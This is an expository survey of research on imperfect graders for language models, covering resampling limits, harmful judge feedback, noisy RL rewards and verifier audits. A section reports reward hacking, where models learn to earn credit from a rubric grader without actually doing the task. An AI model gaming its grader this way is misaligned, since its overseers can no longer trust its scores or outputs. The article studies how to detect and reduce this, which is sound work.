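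With one attempt, the grader gives a score of 38% when the true score is 35%, and anyone who knows its two error rates can correct the difference. With 64 attempts, about a third of the accepted answers are wrong, and you can't tell which ones from the error rates. Going from 5 attempts to 64 adds about two correct answers and 22 wrong ones.

Balanced accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a grader for this job. The grader above scores 0.975, while one that accepted half of the correct answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones would score 0.75. Yet with 64 attempts, the second grader would accept about 70 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, because the generator can make up for a false rejection by trying again.

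### The limits of trying again

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this problem widely known. At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the unit tests. Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval task. They used the benchmark's original tests to select solutions and EvalPlus's much larger set to check which were correct.

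Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. This limits how much a weak model can gain from repeated attempts. If 80% of its passing solutions are correct, more attempts can't raise its accuracy above 80%, so it can't match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found many such cases.

They also calculated how many attempts a developer should allow if a wrong solution does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Easy problems are solved early, so an answer accepted late is more likely to be a wrong answer to a hard problem. For some model families, the best number was much higher when errors did little harm. The experiments covered only short programming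 tasks with tests written by people.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. People rechecked accepted answers and found a larger share wrong on problems that had needed more attempts. Model judges underestimated these errors.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer. For a single problem, that chance levels off at the same ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The formula also allows for related errors. If a generator always gives the same wrong answer and the grader always gives it the same verdict, 64 attempts are no riskier than one. The 96% in the first example is therefore an upper estimate for a grader with that error rate on that problem.

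Related errors also limit how much extra judges help. In Iyengar's data for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, however, using nine verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the generator had 64 attempts.

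Iyengar also found that HumanEval's tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the 2024 result because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

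Selection can help weaker generators more, however, when the judge is a model. Zhou and colleagues had judges filter 64 answers to each problem and measured the accuracy of those that remained. When the same judge filtered both models' answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by about three quarters. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, was little better than the small Qwen2.5-7B at judging strong generators' answers to the easiest and hardest problems.

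A filter can also do harm when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar discarded patches that a model judge rated less than 50% likely to be correct, which cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

A grader can score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, then submit the one with the highest score, as ProofGrader did with sets of 16 proofs. Whether more attempts help then depends on the highest scores rather than the averages, according to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Suppose correct answers score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and wrong ones score 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If both follow a bell curve, a wrong answer is as likely as a correct one to score above 90, and nearly five times as likely to score above 100. With enough attempts, the highest-scored answer will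 usually be wrong.

### When feedback makes answers worse

A grader can also report faults for the generator to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A model wrote 1,080 responses and revised them using different kinds of feedback. One judge saw the response but not the instruction, so it had even less information than a judge in ordinary blind grading.

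The researchers repeated the experiment on HaluEval QA, a set of questions with source texts, and on the GSM8K word problems. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct.

| Feedback before revision | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, no revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
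| Report from a judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact list of faults | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On HaluEval QA, the judge in the second row had the question but not the source. For HaluEval QA and GSM8K, the "list" in the last row indicated only that an answer was wrong.

On IFEval, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when it revised using the uninformed judge's reports. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56, because it could still reread the instruction. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as unmet. The other 146 were side effects of changes the model made elsewhere.

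The damage also accumulated. On a sample of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of the judge's reports and to 68% after three. In a separate test, the judge saw the user's request without the requirements, as might happen if a company kept them in hidden instructions. The share still fell by eight percentage points.

GSM8K was an exception, because telling the model only to revise did the most harm there. The researchers suggest that a model can check a word limit by rereading the instruction but has no new information for checking a finished calculation, so it changes correct answers. Giving the judge the problem didn't reliably help either. Accuracy fell by two points with the first judge and rose by about six with another, Claude Haiku 4.5.

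### Turning verdicts into rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question and a grader scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer key or a unit test usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. With a rubric, the reward can be the share of available points the answer earns.

A grader doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. Correct answers earn a reward at the true positive rate (TPR), and wrong ones at one minus the true negative rate (TNR). The difference between these rates is TPR + TNR − 1, the same factor that shrinks the reported gap between two generators. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a model improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

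That prediction assumes that the grader's errors don't depend on anything else about the answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when every reward was right. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

#### A rubric that grows during training

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better stories without human ratings or a stronger model. For each prompt, a frozen copy of the original model judged eight stories by comparing them in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The method relies on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one.

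The judge first compared the stories on one criterion, such as plot, and the researchers added another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion counted for half of the reward, and the earlier ones shared the rest equally. The researchers chose this interval because models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

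Three professional annotators, who had no part in the training, each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Three judge models from other companies also preferred them, in 59% to 69% of comparisons. The evidence that adding criteria gradually works better than training on a fixed rubric comes from judge models, because the annotators didn't compare the two methods. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily but the stories didn't consistently improve.

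The method also raised the model's score on HealthBench by 14.6%, and by 25.4% on the part whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed. A fixed rubric raised these scores by 8.3% and 7.5%. The health gains have weaker support than the gains in fiction because the researchers based the training criteria on the same HealthBench rubrics that determined the final scores. They also report no separate human comparison of the health answers.

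#### Learning to check without the key

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used reference solutions to train a judge that could later work without them. A model that can't find the mistake in a solution may find it when it can compare the solution with a correct one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give the same feedback without a reference solution as it gave with one, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts.

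They then had a generator revise its answers for up to 20 rounds using this feedback. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had almost never solved, accuracy was 1.5% without a judge, 2.1% with a judge that had no special training, and 21.0% with the trained judge. On hard mathematics problems, final accuracy was roughly twice as high with the trained judge as with an untrained one.

Next, Wu and Raghunathan took a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and trained it using the judge's feedback, with rewards based on the known answers. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard problems, without the judge's help, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Continuing the ordinary training gave no such gain.

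The researchers scored all these results against known answers, so the trained judge couldn't inflate them. This is stronger confirmation than another model's opinion, although a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. The method doesn't need experts' ratings of reported faults, which DeepSeekMath-V2's second checker learned from. But somebody still has to solve the training problems, and the experiments don't show whether the judge would work on unsolved problems.

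### Does training only teach a model to please the grader?

Training rewards whatever the grader accepts, so models can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement. For example, the share of answers the grader accepts could rise from 50% to 70% while the share that are correct falls from 45% to 40%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, which contains the questions, the answers and the grader's verdicts. The record would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were wrong, so more data from the same grader can't help, and developers need information from another source.

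#### Graders kept out of training

One source is a second grader whose verdicts don't affect the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the same answers.

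With the weak grader, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The model trained with the weak grader peaked on HealthBench partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

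However, a stronger grader didn't correct for what the rubric left out. Judges with the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original. Judges without the rubric preferred the original and found the trained model's answers less accurate and less concise. A second grader using the same rubric would miss these problems.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Rubric Dropout*. As they trained a model on medical rubrics, the training grader's score for the model's answers on a separate test rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then fell. Harsher grading could explain the stronger judge's lower scores, but not why they fell while the training grader's rose. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks.

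They reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Late in training, this raised the scores given by the stronger judge by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the largest model's score fell 16 points from its peak instead of 22.

Held-out graders are also models, and graders from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the training grader and the held-out grader both accept a certain kind of wrong answer, both can give higher scores to a model that learns to produce it.

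#### Fresh audits by people

People can check a sample of the answers that a grader accepts. Moya and colleagues show how to use the results in training to make a model less likely to give wrong answers that the grader accepts and more likely to give correct ones, if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the grader's rewards. The method worked in simple simulated tasks and with a language model. Their analysis assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer, which is often untrue.

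Audits have to be repeated because the model's answers change as it learns. Judges catch fewer of a stronger generator's errors, so an error rate measured at the start of training may be far too low by the end. Samples also have to be large, because if 2% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no wrong answers 36% of the time. The findings of *Mining or Synthesis?* suggest looking first at problems that took many attempts.

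Some audits can find a grader's mistakes without using people. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematics answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers. This method finds false rejections, but people or a better check still have to find most false acceptances.

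#### Checks that settle correctness

If a check never accepts a wrong answer, extra attempts can't get one accepted, and training can't reward one. If a check's errors are independent, it can keep the risk of accepting any wrong answer in 64 attempts below 1% by accepting no more than about one wrong answer in 6,400. Thirteen rounds of Freivalds' algorithm are enough to do this for a matrix product. A training run may involve millions of answers, so it needs a much lower error rate or a check that is always right.

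A proof checker such as Lean comes closest, if it has no bugs and the formal statement is right. But an audit described in *Checking the Checkers* found 4,833 possible faults in five formal-proof benchmarks and confirmed 398 of the faults by computer. Some statements were so weak that they were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove. A model trained on the weak ones could earn full reward for a valid proof that didn't solve the intended problem.
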